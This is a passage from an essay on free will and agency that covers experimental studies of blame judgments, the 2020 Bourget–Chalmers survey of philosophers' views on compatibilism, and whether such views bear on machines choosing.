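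People give each other accountability, as they give each other the right to sign a contract. A court may decide that a firm can owe money or that a river can sue. But neither a court nor the owners of the vacuum cleaner can decide whether it has a map and would go round the other side if someone moved the chair. If most owners believed it had no map, an engineer could show them that they were wrong.

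The same limit applies to the experiments on human beings. They show that people are more willing to hold someone in a determined universe responsible if he is a rapist than if he is a tax cheat, and if the story mentions wishes instead of neurons. If neither difference is relevant to whether someone is responsible, at least some of those judgements must be mistaken, but the percentages don't show which. The researchers also didn't usually ask about agency in the modest sense. They told readers that John "decided" to have the fries, and asked whether he was free or to blame. The questions about bypassing come closest, because someone whose wishes had no effect on what he did wouldn't be pursuing a goal.

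Philosophers are less likely than students to misread a definition of determinism, so their opinions may be a better guide. In a 2020 survey, David Bourget and David Chalmers asked philosophers, "Free will: compatibilism, libertarianism, or no free will?" Libertarianism is the view that people have free will and that determinism would rule it out. About 59 per cent accepted or leaned towards compatibilism, 19 per cent libertarianism and 11 per cent no free will. The share of compatibilists was almost the same in 2009.

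The figure shows that compatibilism has wide support among people who know the arguments against it. It is weak evidence that the view is correct, since most philosophers have been wrong before, and people who find compatibilism absurd may be less likely to specialize in the subject. The figure is also easy to misuse in an argument about machines, because a philosopher who chose compatibilism has said only that a determined being could be free. She may still think that no program has ever chosen anything, which the question didn't cover.
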